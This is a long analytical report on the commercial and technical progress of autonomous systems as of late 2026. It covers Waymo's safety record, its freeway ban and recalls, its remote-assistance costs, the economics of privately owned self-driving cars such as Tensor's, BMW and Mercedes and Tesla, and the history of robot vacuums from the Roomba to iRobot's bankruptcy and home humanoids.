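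California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the department considered the service an "imminent hazard" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere, but kept testing with specialists at the wheel. It had offered the rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Later that month it recalled its whole fleet, 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. It did not yet have a remedy when it filed the recall concerning closed freeway lanes.

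Waymo's cars had met closed lanes many times by June, and its engineers had changed the software, but the cars still drove into them, unlike the imaginary car, which needed to meet each odd situation only once. Construction zones vary widely in their arrangement of cones, trucks, signs and workers, so a fix that works for one may fail for the next. School buses have caused similar trouble. Federal regulators opened a recall query in November into Waymo cars that had passed stopped buses, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed a fix.

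Losing freeways matters commercially because of airport trips, which Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon, says in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* make up a huge share of the value Waymo could gain. But the taxis kept running on ordinary streets. A company that controls its operating domain can drop a whole class of road in a day and still have a business, so one weakness is less likely to end the service.

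### What the safety record can prove

Waymo says that through June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. It claims they had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. Sataua (2026) reports these company figures in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

Peer-reviewed work covers fewer miles. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crash rates of the company's cars over 56.7 million miles, up to January of that year, with those of human drivers in the same cities. They counted every crash involving a Waymo, whoever caused it, and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians.

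The human benchmark is partly an estimate, because people often don't report minor crashes to the police, but the differences are large enough that modest errors in it would not erase them. The researchers also worked for the company they were assessing, although American rules require firms to report crashes of automated cars, so outsiders can check many of them. A bigger limitation is that the study compared driving on city streets, so it doesn't show whether the cars are safe on freeways. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from earlier miles may not reflect how the present system performs.

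Deaths are harder to assess because they are so rare. Suppose that they occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile. The chance of seeing none in *n* miles is then

$$e^{-rn}$$

This chance is 5% when *rn* is about 3. Any rate above about 3/*n* would produce at least one death more than 95% of the time, so *n* miles without a death give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

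In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the statistical rule of three to driverless cars. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

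Waymo's cars had driven just short of that distance by June and have almost certainly passed it since. But in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, killing a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but a count that ignores fault has to include the crash. With one death, the limit rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. The national average is also a lenient standard, since it includes old cars and fast rural roads. The evidence on Waymo's safety is therefore much stronger for injuries than for deaths.

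Tesla reported no "notable incidents" in the 380,000 unsupervised miles it had driven by its July update. Even if that is right, by the same rule it shows only that such incidents happen less than about once per 127,000 miles.

Crash figures also leave out some of what worries regulators. Waymo's freeway incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. In June a CNN analysis found hundreds of reported cases in which robotaxis ran red lights, drove into oncoming traffic or came within inches of pedestrians. Waymo replied that these were largely isolated and that most rides were uneventful. The cars may well crash less than people do and still make mistakes that people rarely make. Road workers depend on drivers staying out of coned-off areas, and a low average crash rate over millions of ordinary miles is weak evidence that the cars will do so.

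### Human help, empty miles and profit per ride

Waymo's remote staff might tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. According to Brooks, the company also relies on customer agents, who answer passengers reporting a problem, and gig workers, who go out to a car to shut a door that a passenger left open. Hubbard's count of assistance stops includes only the remote team's work, so the total amount of human help is larger.

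The table compares two quarters of 2026 in California, using Hubbard's figures and calculations based on them. Some second-quarter values are approximate.

| Waymo in California | April to June | July to September |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rides | 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | 28.2 million | 33.3 million |
| Miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles driven per ride | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
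| Remote-assistance stops per 100 rides | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Collisions per million miles | 10.3 | 6.0 |

Remote staff helped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter. The rate per mile did not change, but each ride involved more driving and so needed more help. The cost is probably small. If staff spent ten minutes each time they helped, at $30 an hour, the total would be about $810,000, or 20 cents a ride. Even if they spent three-quarters of their time waiting for calls, the cost would be only about 80 cents a ride.

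Staffing is harder when many cars need help at once. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets as their requests for help piled up. Brooks also blames the taxis for a jam of several hours in the north of the city on 4 July 2026, when crowds came to see fireworks. To avoid such failures, a company needs enough staff to meet peak demand or cars that can manage without them.

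Empty miles probably cost Waymo more than remote help does. Assuming a mile costs $1 to drive, the rise from 6.7 to 8.2 miles per ride adds $1.50 to the cost of each ride. Hubbard suggests that the rise may have occurred because the fleet grew ahead of demand, cars were preparing for new territory, or the partial return to freeways left cars badly placed. A fleet too large for demand would be a warning about the business, but the other two causes could be temporary.

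Outsiders do not know whether an average Waymo ride makes money, because Alphabet, its parent company, does not publish separate accounts for Waymo. Alphabet's Other Bets division, which includes Waymo and several other businesses, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $372 million. The loss is more than $300 for each of the roughly 6.5 million rides that Waymo gives in a quarter, but it also covers the other businesses and presumably the preparation of cities that are not yet open. The division's revenue is also a poor guide to Waymo's business, since it rose only 8% in a year in which Waymo's third-quarter rides in California rose 53%.

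Pony.ai said in November 2025 that its newest taxis had broken even per vehicle in Guangzhou, China. The company made this calculation itself, for one city, and left out the cost of developing the technology. Waymo has not published an equivalent figure, so its expansion is still better evidence of what investors and lenders expect than of what a ride earns.

### Slow scaling or a dependent service

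Brooks accepts that Waymo appears to have delivered a taxi service, but not the self-driving one that developers promised. Reimer also points to the people behind the scenes and prefers to call the cars "highly automated". Brooks doubts that Waymo can expand from about ten major cities in 2026 to fifty in 2027.

A driverless taxi service can grow while relying on remote human help, as airlines have while relying on air traffic controllers. That help would hold Waymo back if it cost too much, which looks unlikely at four stops per 100 rides, or if it failed when many cars needed it at once, which has already happened. The flat rate of interventions per mile is a reason for caution, because at that rate ten times as much driving would require about ten times as many interventions. However, two quarters are too few to show a trend, and Waymo was adding territory at the time, which may have hidden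 improvement on roads where it already operated.

The dependence on chosen areas is more serious. In August, California's regulators approved Waymo's expansion across 18 counties, and the area Waymo reports on grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Hubbard treats the larger area as a statement of where Waymo intends to operate, because the public data do not show where the rides took place. The freeway bans show that years of good driving on city streets did not prepare the cars for every nearby road.

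On the evidence to December 2026, Waymo has not saturated prematurely. Its California rides in September were 50% higher than a year earlier, its collision rate there had fallen, and it had more than doubled its number of cities since February. But it has expanded by adding places one at a time, and has sometimes had to withdraw from roads it already served. A taxi company can operate within these limits because it can decline any trip that would take a car outside its domain, but a family that bought the car would have to make that trip some other way.

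## Self-driving cars for private owners

People who buy a car expect to take it anywhere, including places that no taxi company has chosen to serve. By December 2026, no company appeared to have delivered a Level 4 car, which needs no driver under the conditions it was designed for, to a private buyer. BMW and Mercedes sold Level 3 cars, in which the driver may look away until alerted to take over, but both have since withdrawn the option. The highest level private buyers can get is Level 2, which requires them to supervise the car all the time.

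### Trips outside the operating domain

A driverless car may be able to drive most roads and still complete a much smaller share of trips, because it needs a driver if it can't handle any one part of the route. Suppose a trip depends on five things: the street at home, the freeway, the weather, any roadworks and the parking at the destination. If the car can handle each of these 95% of the time, and the problems arise independently, it can complete about 77% of trips (0.95^5 ≈ 0.77) and would need a driver for the other 23%.

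A steering wheel solves much of this problem, since the owner can drive the remaining stretch. But then someone with a licence has to be in the car, sober and awake. The car can't go by itself to fetch a child from school, and people too old or ill to drive, who might gain the most from it, can use it only for trips it is sure to finish.

Self-driving laws also vary by state. A taxi company needs approval only where it operates, but a private car can cross state lines. *Autonomous Vehicles In The US* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that New York requires a licensed safety driver behind the wheel, while Texas, Arizona and Florida allow tests with nobody in the car. A federal bill to replace the state rules reached a House committee in February 2026 and had gone no further by October.

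### The cost of equipment per mile

A taxi can spread the cost of its equipment over far more miles than a family car, which sits idle for most of the day. Waymo has not published what its cars cost. Understanding Robots' *How Waymo plans to grow its fleet and stay ahead of Tesla* divides a rumoured cost of $150,000 for each of the older Jaguars into about $70,000 for the car, $30,000 for sensors and other hardware, and $50,000 for installing them.

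Take an invented car whose self-driving equipment costs $50,000, fitting included, and lasts five years. If the car covers *m* miles a year, the equipment costs

$$\frac{\$50{,}000}{5m}$$

per mile. For a taxi driven 50,000 miles a year this is $0.20. If 48% of the taxi's miles are empty, as Waymo's recently were in California, it is about $0.38 for each mile with a rider. For a private car driven 12,000 miles a year it is $0.83.

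The taxi also replaces a paid driver. At an average of 20 miles an hour, 50,000 miles take 2,500 hours, and a driver paid $20 an hour would cost $50,000 a year, five times the yearly cost of the equipment. A family has no driver's wages to save. At 30 miles an hour, its 12,000 miles take 400 hours, so the owner would pay $25 for each hour the car drives. Some people would gladly pay that, but the price doubles to $50 an hour if the car can do only half the driving.

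The example may be unfair to the private car, which after five years has covered only 60,000 miles against the taxi's 250,000. If its equipment lasted ten years, the cost would fall to about $0.42 a mile. But electronics can become obsolete before they wear out. Understanding AI's *Why it might not make sense for you to own a self-driving car* notes that the computers in Teslas sold from 2019 to 2023 could perform 144 trillion operations a second, while Tesla's next chip will reportedly manage 2,500 trillion. The newest cars with the older computer are only about three years old, but according to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US*, Tesla has told owners who bought its driving software for that computer that their hardware can't support unsupervised driving, and it has announced no clear plan for upgrades.

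Cheaper equipment helps private owners more than it helps taxi companies. Each $10,000 off the price lowers the cost per mile by about 17 cents for a private car and 4 cents for a taxi. The private car's equipment would have to cost about $23,000 to match the taxi's $0.38 a mile. Installing the equipment at the factory could remove much of the difference. Toyota (2026) plans to assemble a car and install Waymo's hardware in one plant in Japan, though these cars are meant to be taxis.

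An owner could also hire the car out. If the car drove an extra 20,000 miles a year as a taxi, the equipment in the example would cost $0.31 a mile. The start-up Tensor has held talks on this with the ride-hailing company Lyft. According to Auto.cz's *Nebaví vás řídit, ale chcete vlastnit auto?*, such use starts to erase the distinction between a private car and a robotaxi. But many owners may not want the trouble. In a YouGov survey, 43% of Americans said they would turn down the chance to earn money from their own self-driving car while they slept.

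### Upkeep, remote help and liability

Tensor plans to sell the first Level 4 car built for private owners, so it has had to find other ways to provide the upkeep that robotaxis get at a depot. The company, formerly called AutoX, ran a robotaxi service in China but gave it up. Its car has 37 cameras, 5 laser scanners and 11 radars. According to Understanding AI, a large water tank under the bonnet supplies water to wash them and should last for months between refills. Every few months, the car might drive itself to a dealer for maintenance and calibration. Tensor will charge a monthly fee for service and support. Its marketing chief, Amy Luca, said that whether the owner would pay for a broken sensor "depends on how it broke".

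Remote assistance looks affordable next to the equipment, which costs $10,000 a year. If a private car needed help as often as Waymo's taxis in California recently have, it would need it about 59 times in a year of 12,000 miles. With the same call length and wages as in the estimate for those taxis, the owner would pay about $290 a year, or nearly $1,200 if staff spend three-quarters of their time waiting. Private cars would go to less familiar places, and many would need help during the same rush hours, so the real cost could be higher, but it would still be less than the cost of the equipment.

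Liability is harder to price. When software drives the car, the company that made it has to take responsibility for a crash, as the car-industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid explained in KTVU's *San Jose startup unveils first consumer-focused fully autonomous car*. If a company sold 100,000 cars and each drove itself 12,000 miles a year, together they would cover 1.2 billion miles a year. At the average American death rate, crashes involving these cars would kill about 13 people a year. If the cars were five times safer than average, crashes would still kill two or three people a year.

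Privately owned self-driving cars would save lives and probably reduce the total cost of crashes, but the manufacturer would face claims that are now spread among thousands of drivers and their insurers. A single software fault could cause many crashes. The manufacturer could recover the expected cost of claims through the car's price or a monthly fee, but it would need a safety record to set that charge, and the first maker of such a car doesn't have one. It would also depend on owners to bring their cars in for maintenance, whereas a taxi company can keep a car with a misaligned sensor in the depot.

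These costs push Tensor towards the very top of the market. Its car has eight Nvidia chips. One version of the chip retails for $3,499, so the chips alone could cost about $28,000. When Understanding AI asked about the car's price, Luca answered "luxury". Il Messaggero's *Tensor Robocar, non solo taxi driverless* gave an expected starting price of $200,000.

Tensor (2026) said in March that it would begin production that year and sell the car in the United Arab Emirates, the European Union and the United States. In August it was still promising deliveries in 2026, according to *Tensor показала личный автомобиль с автопилотом четвёртого уровня* (Darth Sahara, 2026). No deliveries had been reported by December.

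### Why BMW and Mercedes withdrew Level 3

BMW and Mercedes reduced these costs by limiting Level 3 to a narrow range of driving conditions. BMW offered its system on the 7 Series in Germany from March 2024. It worked on approved motorways at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It’s Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026) lists construction zones, toll plazas, rain and near-freezing weather among the conditions the system could not handle. The option cost €5,110 (nearly $6,000). In March 2026 BMW said demand was too low for the system to be profitable and left it off the updated 7 Series.

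The replacement is a Level 2 system that costs €1,450 on another BMW model. It allows hands-free driving on approved motorways at up to 130 km/h, as long as the driver watches the road (BMWBLOG, *BMW 7 Series Facelift Losing Level 3 Autonomous Driving Tech*, 2026). BMW plans to extend supervised driving to city turns, intersections and roundabouts in 2027 (Padeanu, *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities*, 2026).

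Mercedes began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022. The system worked at up to 60 km/h at first and later at up to 95 km/h. The option cost €6,000 to €9,000 on an S-Class, according to *Mercedes macht wohl Pause mit Fahrassistenz nach Level 3* (2026). American drivers could use it only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph. They paid $2,500 a year on top of the hardware price, as Jacobs reports in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the updated S-Class in 2026.

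A driver who spends 20 hours a year in slow motorway traffic and keeps the car for five years would have paid about €51 for each hour that BMW's system drove. The American Mercedes subscription alone would have cost $125 an hour. Buyers who refused to pay that much for help in traffic jams might still want a car that drives the whole way to work, so the poor sales are weak evidence about demand for driverless cars in general.

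Mercedes couldn't easily improve the system with the same equipment. The old computer had reached its limit at 95 km/h, according to auto motor und sport's *Keine Level-3-Autonomie mehr*. Mercedes had also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the laser scanners and later declared bankruptcy. The company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, conceded in Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that Mercedes had introduced Level 3 before working out what customers wanted. He expects Level 4 in Mercedes production cars only after 2030. Motor1 concludes that Mercedes will skip Level 3, but Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the company is still developing a version for 130 km/h, without a release date.

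Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its own Level 3 system was ready, but shelved it before selling it. 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) attributes that decision to cost, technical difficulty and doubtful demand. It also cites an analysis by the data firm Mobility Global describing Level 3 as expensive, narrow in range and rarely used. Level 3 therefore saturated prematurely in its first market, at least for now.

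Other carmakers are still trying. Volkswagen began Level 3 tests in Hefei, China, in October and hopes to deliver cars in 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*. General Motors plans to let drivers look away on highways from 2028, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and to add other roads later. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, hopes any GM vehicle will eventually drive itself anywhere, according to La Opinión's *Cadillac estrenará la IA de GM y el Escalade IQ tendrá autonomía* (2026).

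Waymo's technology may also reach private cars, but nobody has set a date. In April 2025 Sundar Pichai, who runs Waymo's parent company, spoke of "future optionality around personal ownership", according to PYMNTS's *Waymo and Toyota Explore Partnership to Bring Self-Driving Tech to Personal Vehicles*. In November 2026 Toyota and Waymo announced that they would test a taxi fleet in Japan in 2027, but said only that they would "continue to explore" the technology for personally owned cars.

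### What surveys can show about demand

In a Gallup poll of American adults on 1–16 October 2025, 19% said they would own or lease a driverless car if such cars were easy to get within 20 years. Another 73% preferred to own a car they drive themselves, as James reports in *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*. The share who would own or lease a driverless car was the same as in 2018, even though the share who expected such cars to be common within five years had risen from 19% to 31%.

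Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer cites this poll to argue that weak demand and slow regulation, rather than technology, are holding driverless cars back. The poll doesn't support so strong a conclusion. A fifth of American adults is roughly 50 million people, enough for a large first market. Respondents were also judging a product that nobody could buy, without knowing its price. Most of the 19% would presumably lose interest if the car cost $200,000, and some of the others might become interested if self-driving added only a few thousand dollars to the price.

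Riding in a driverless car seems to make people more comfortable with the idea, though surveys probably exaggerate the effect. In February 2026 Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults and found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 40% of those who had taken a ride would be very or extremely comfortable, compared with 5% of everyone else. But people who are already comfortable with the idea are more likely to take a ride. Cox Automotive partly avoided this problem by asking riders whether their own opinion had changed, and 83% said it had improved, according to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026).

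The same survey found that 55% of Americans are open to using robotaxis, according to Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns*. That is almost three times the share who told Gallup they would own or lease a driverless car. The surveys asked different people different questions, but a large gap is plausible because a passenger who dislikes a robotaxi ride loses only the fare.

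### Tesla's supervised and unsupervised driving

By 21 October 2026, Tesla had not enabled unsupervised driving on any customer's car. That day its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave the second quarter of 2027 as the new target. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the first step would be to let owners add their cars to Tesla's taxi fleet. The cars would drive unsupervised only where the taxis already operate. Most of those zones cover small parts of six metropolitan areas, and the taxis largely keep to slower roads within them. *Tesla will let you add your Model Y to its Robotaxi fleet* (Mehrotra, 2026) notes that Tesla had not explained who would insure the cars or how much owners would earn.

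For the owner, this would be more like leasing a car to a taxi company than having a driverless car. Elon Musk also plans to sell consumers the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built taxi, for under $30,000, according to Teslarati's *Tesla starts removing outright Full Self-Driving purchase option at time of order* (2026). That price would largely solve the problem of equipment cost. But the car has no steering wheel, so an owner couldn't drive it outside the approved area.

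Tesla owners already have Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Level 2 system that steers, changes lanes and obeys traffic signals on city streets. In January 2026 it cost $99 a month in the United States. Some owners use it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips*, but the driver remains responsible even while the system is driving. In Europe, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving after Germany called the original name misleading, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*.

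### Can supervised cars improve until supervision ends?

Tesla's system is an example of another possible way to reach private owners. A carmaker sells supervised driving in millions of ordinary cars, uses data from those cars to improve the software, and stops requiring supervision once the software is good enough. Waymo began with driverless cars in a small area and is expanding that area, whereas a supervised car already works on most kinds of road, but the carmaker still has to eliminate the need for a driver.

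The best argument for this approach is the amount of driving it yields. By October 2025, drivers had covered 700 million miles with Super Cruise, General Motors' supervised system, according to Axios' *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement* (2025). A year later, Kiến Thức's *GM sắp có công nghệ chạy ôtô cao tốc không cần giữ* put the total at more than 1.2 billion, over four times Waymo's driverless mileage to June. If a million owners each drove 5,000 supervised miles a year, a situation that arises once per 10 million miles would occur about 500 times a year across the fleet.

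Customers also pay for the equipment and the driving. A million subscribers at $99 a month would bring in about $1.2 billion a year. This is the kind of market ladder Moravec described. But the income could slow the last step, because a company has less reason to take on liability if it is already being paid while its customers carry most of it.

Supervised miles are a poorer test than driverless ones. When a driver takes over, nobody finds out whether the car would have crashed, so engineers have to estimate that in simulation. Super Cruise's miles also come only from conditions in which the system works.

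The driver's attention is a bigger difficulty. Suppose a system makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99% of these mistakes. One mistake gets through every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it errs once every 10,000 miles, but the driver, who now has little to do, starts to daydream and catches only 90%. One mistake still gets through every 100,000 miles, so the tenfold improvement in the software has made the car no safer.

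The company also cannot remove the driver at that point, because ten times as many mistakes would go uncorrected. The software has to improve tenfold again to match the supervised car. Until then, the car depends on a driver who has grown used to trusting it.

Carmakers try to keep drivers alert with cameras. BMW's Level 2 system won't move off from a traffic light if the driver isn't looking at the road. A camera can track where the driver is looking but is less able to detect whether the driver is thinking about the traffic. Anderson, who helped build Tesla's earlier Autopilot system before joining General Motors, argues that expecting drivers to be ready at a moment's notice has not worked. In *General Motors to launch eyes-off self-driving Cadillac Escalade IQ*, Jacobs describes how GM's planned system would warn the driver with sounds, lights and vibration, then find a safe place to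 stop if the driver didn't respond.

Regulators have doubts about supervised driving too. In 2025 the American road safety agency opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Tesla moves full self-driving software to monthly subscription plan* (2026). The number of reports is a poor measure of how often the system fails, since drivers caught an unknown number of other mistakes and may not have reported them.

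A company would take on liability abruptly if it ended supervision everywhere at once. A software update to a million cars that each drive 12,000 miles a year would make the company responsible for 12 billion miles of driving a year, about 44 times what Waymo had driven in total by June. A company can limit the risk by ending supervision on one type of road at a time. GM calls its version a "domain-by-domain rollout". Tesla also plans to begin in limited areas with customers' cars. Both companies would then face Waymo's problem of enlarging the domain, though with many more cars already on the road.

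### Whether Level 2 and Level 4 software are interchangeable

Improving a supervised system could never produce a driverless one if the two kinds of software had nothing in common. Jeon Byeong-wook, who heads a self-driving laboratory at the Korea Automotive Technology Institute, calls the AI models for Level 2 (supervised) and Level 4 (driverless) "fundamentally incompatible". He explains in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai goes driverless in Las Vegas, but consumers face a longer road* that driverless cars carry many sensors and that engineers tailor the models to them. A model that learned to drive with laser scanners won't work properly in a car without them unless engineers adapt it.

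Hyundai's plans fit this view. Its joint venture Motional runs paid driverless taxis in Las Vegas, each with more than 30 sensors. Yet Hyundai's first supervised city-driving system for customers isn't due until the second half of 2028 and will use Nvidia's technology. Hyundai's own system, Atria AI, is due a year later. High-performance laser scanners still cost several million won, or a few thousand dollars, so Hyundai can't simply put Motional's equipment into a family car.

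But Jeon's claim is too strong as a general rule. The levels only assign responsibility, so a supervised car and a driverless one can use the same sensors and model. Tesla develops its supervised software and driverless taxis on one platform, and Hyundai itself hopes to extend Atria to Level 4. The methods are also converging. Newer supervised systems learn to drive from large amounts of data, and robotaxi companies, which have relied on detailed maps and hand-written rules, have begun to use learned models too.

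Missing hardware is harder to fix than missing software, because a software update can't add a sensor. Mercedes uses laser scanners as a backup when the sun blinds a camera. The updated S-Class has a powerful new computer but went on sale without the scanners, and in January Mercedes had not decided whether it could add them later.

Tesla's taxis and customer cars share a platform, but the taxis drive unsupervised only in small zones, so they don't yet show that the software is ready to drive alone wherever customers use it. Under Tesla's plan for 2027, a customer's car would drive unsupervised inside a zone and need a supervising driver outside it, which would allow a more direct comparison.

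## Robot vacuum cleaners and the general home robot

Families already buy robot vacuum cleaners and run them unsupervised in rooms that nobody has arranged for a robot, while private buyers still cannot use a car this way. These machines are the most direct test of the market ladder, because Moravec predicted in 1999 that small home vacuum cleaners would come first and more capable home robots would follow. The vacuum cleaners arrived early and sold in the tens of millions, but iRobot, the American company which made the best-known model, went bankrupt in December 2025 without having sold a home robot with hands.

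### How the first Roomba cleaned a floor

Joe Jones and Paul Sandin, two engineers at iRobot, proposed a cheap floor-cleaning robot in 1999, and the company gave them two weeks and $10,000 to build a prototype. The Roomba went on sale in September 2002. According to *Vacuum Cleaners (Annotated)* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), it had only 512 bytes of working memory, about enough for a short paragraph of text. The Roomba cost a tenth as much as the Electrolux Trilobite, the first commercial home robot, which had come out a year earlier.

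The control program needed at least two behaviours, as Jones (2020) explains in *Don’t Fear the Robot*. One, called Cruise, always commanded the motors to drive forward. The other, Escape, used two switches in the front bumper. If the robot hit something on its left, Escape commanded the motors to spin it to the right, and vice versa. When the two commands conflicted, Escape took priority. The robot was round, with its drive wheels on the diameter, so it could always turn on the spot to get free.

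A person cleans a floor in rows, but a robot can do that only if it knows where it is. Around 2000, position sensors would have added more than $1,000 to the Roomba's cost. Moving at random cost nothing and worked well enough. Suppose that a wandering robot's brush sweeps a total area *k* times the size of the floor. If it is equally likely to sweep any spot, the share of the floor it misses is about

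$$e^{-k}$$

When *k* is 3, the robot misses 5% of the floor. If it misses a random 5% each day, the chance that it misses a given spot three days in a row is about one in 8,000. Real robots do worse because they tend to miss the same corners, but a missed crumb does no harm, and the robot can pick it up on a later run.

Daily cleaning also solved the power problem. An ordinary vacuum cleaner draws about 1,400 watts, which would have emptied the Roomba's battery in about a minute. Jones and Sandin instead adapted the carpet sweeper, which Melville Bissell patented in 1876. A sweeper cleans less deeply, but a robot that runs every day doesn't give dirt time to work into the carpet. When a focus group heard that the robot had no vacuum, its members halved the price they would pay, so the team added a three-watt one.

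Later models could recharge themselves and deal with cords and rug tassels. By 2016 some also used visual mapping, in which a robot builds a map from camera images while working out its position on it. The product came before the better maps, which followed once computing was cheap enough. Moravec had expected the opposite order, with better maps making the home vacuum cleaner possible.

### Why the sales did not lead to other chores

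Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, says the company has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes. Stone and his co-authors, including Brooks, had already concluded in 2016 that the many other home robots people expected had not appeared. They pointed out that robot vacuum cleaners stay on one flat area while real homes have steps and stairs, that robot hardware was hard to build, and that people would pay for few other applications.

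Most other chores need hands, and mistakes do more damage. Owners would soon stop using a kitchen robot that dropped one plate in a hundred. A household robot would also need to know things that a floor cleaner can ignore. In *What AIs are not Learning (and Why)*, Stefik (2024) asks how it would know where a family keeps its pans, which clothes need washing or which plants are weeds. A vacuum cleaner's map can show where the table is, but not how to pick up a wine glass from it.

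Little of the Roomba's hardware carried over to general home robots either, because a low disc on wheels shares few parts with a machine that reaches shelves. Many of the parts that now make robots cheaper came from other products. Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, credits smartphones for cheap cameras and motion sensors, and electric scooters for strong motors and batteries. So robot makers would probably have had most of these savings without the Roomba.

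Jones's advice to robot designers suggests another reason. He wanted every robot to be the simplest and cheapest machine that could do one job, and wrote that "anything superfluous, even intelligence, works against marketplace success". If he is right, a company that succeeds in its first market has a reason not to develop the abilities it would need in the next. An arm, for example, would have been useless for vacuuming, and a rival without one could have charged less.

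iRobot did try other products, including mopping robots, a pool cleaner and a gutter cleaner. It announced a robotic lawn mower in 2019 but postponed it the following year. All of these did what the Roomba did, which was to move a cleaning or cutting tool over a surface.

iRobot then lost the income that might have paid for something more ambitious. Its revenue peaked at about $1.56 billion in 2021, when it spent about $160 million on research and development. By 2024 revenue had fallen to about $680 million. Chinese makers such as Roborock and Ecovacs had taken customers from iRobot by selling robots that mapped with lasers and also mopped, often at lower prices. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022 but abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected. iRobot then cut about a third of its staff and paused work on everything except floor care.

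On 14 December 2025, iRobot (2025) announced that Shenzhen Picea Robotics, its lender and main manufacturer, would take it over through a bankruptcy court. Picea also sells robot vacuums. The plan took effect on 23 January 2026 and cancelled the existing shares, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. iRobot still had 42% of the American robot vacuum market when it filed, as Liebergall (2025) reports in *Roomba bites the dust*. A large share of that market was therefore not enough to keep the company independent, let alone pay for the development of a general home robot.

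Even in its good years, iRobot could not have paid for the methods now used to train robots. Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, has committed $3.5 billion in computing to train the AI model that controls its robots, according to Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. To match that sum, iRobot would have needed its entire research budget for 22 years at the 2021 rate. The money for humanoid robots, which had little to do with the Roomba's sales, came from investors, many of whom had seen learning from large amounts of data succeed with speech, images and text.

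### Robots with arms and robots with faces

Other companies tried to go straight to the general home robot. In about 2008, videos showed PR1, a prototype from Stanford University, tidying a living room while a person controlled it remotely. Its designers moved to Willow Garage, a private robotics laboratory in California, which released its successor, PR2, in 2010. That year, Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and colleagues at Berkeley programmed a PR2 to fold towels it had not handled before. It folded all 50, but took about 25 minutes per towel. The robot cost $400,000, so its buyers were mostly laboratories, and Willow Garage had largely shut down by early 2014.

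Social robots were much cheaper because they did much less. Jibo, for example, was a talking tabletop robot without arms, and Kuri was a small robot on wheels. Jones listed both among eleven robot ventures that had followed the Roomba and were out of business by 2020. In his view, a charming robot with no definite job loses its value once its owner has seen all its tricks. But some ventures on his list made robots with definite jobs. Laundroid was a machine for folding laundry, and Rethink Robotics, Brooks's second robot company, had sold thousands of one-armed or two-armed robots to factories.

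### NEO and its remote operators

The California company 1X began taking orders for a home humanoid called NEO in October 2025. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. In autumn 2026, 1X still promised on its order page that American deliveries would start that year, with subscriptions later and other countries from 2027. The company does not appear to have published how many robots it has delivered to customers.

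The first NEO robots will be able to do only basic tasks on their own. For anything else, owners can book a session in "Expert Mode", in which a 1X employee in the United States sees through the robot's cameras and controls it using a virtual-reality headset. The robot's software can then learn from the session. Owners can mark rooms such as the bathroom as off limits, but SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* points out that the robot then can't clean them.

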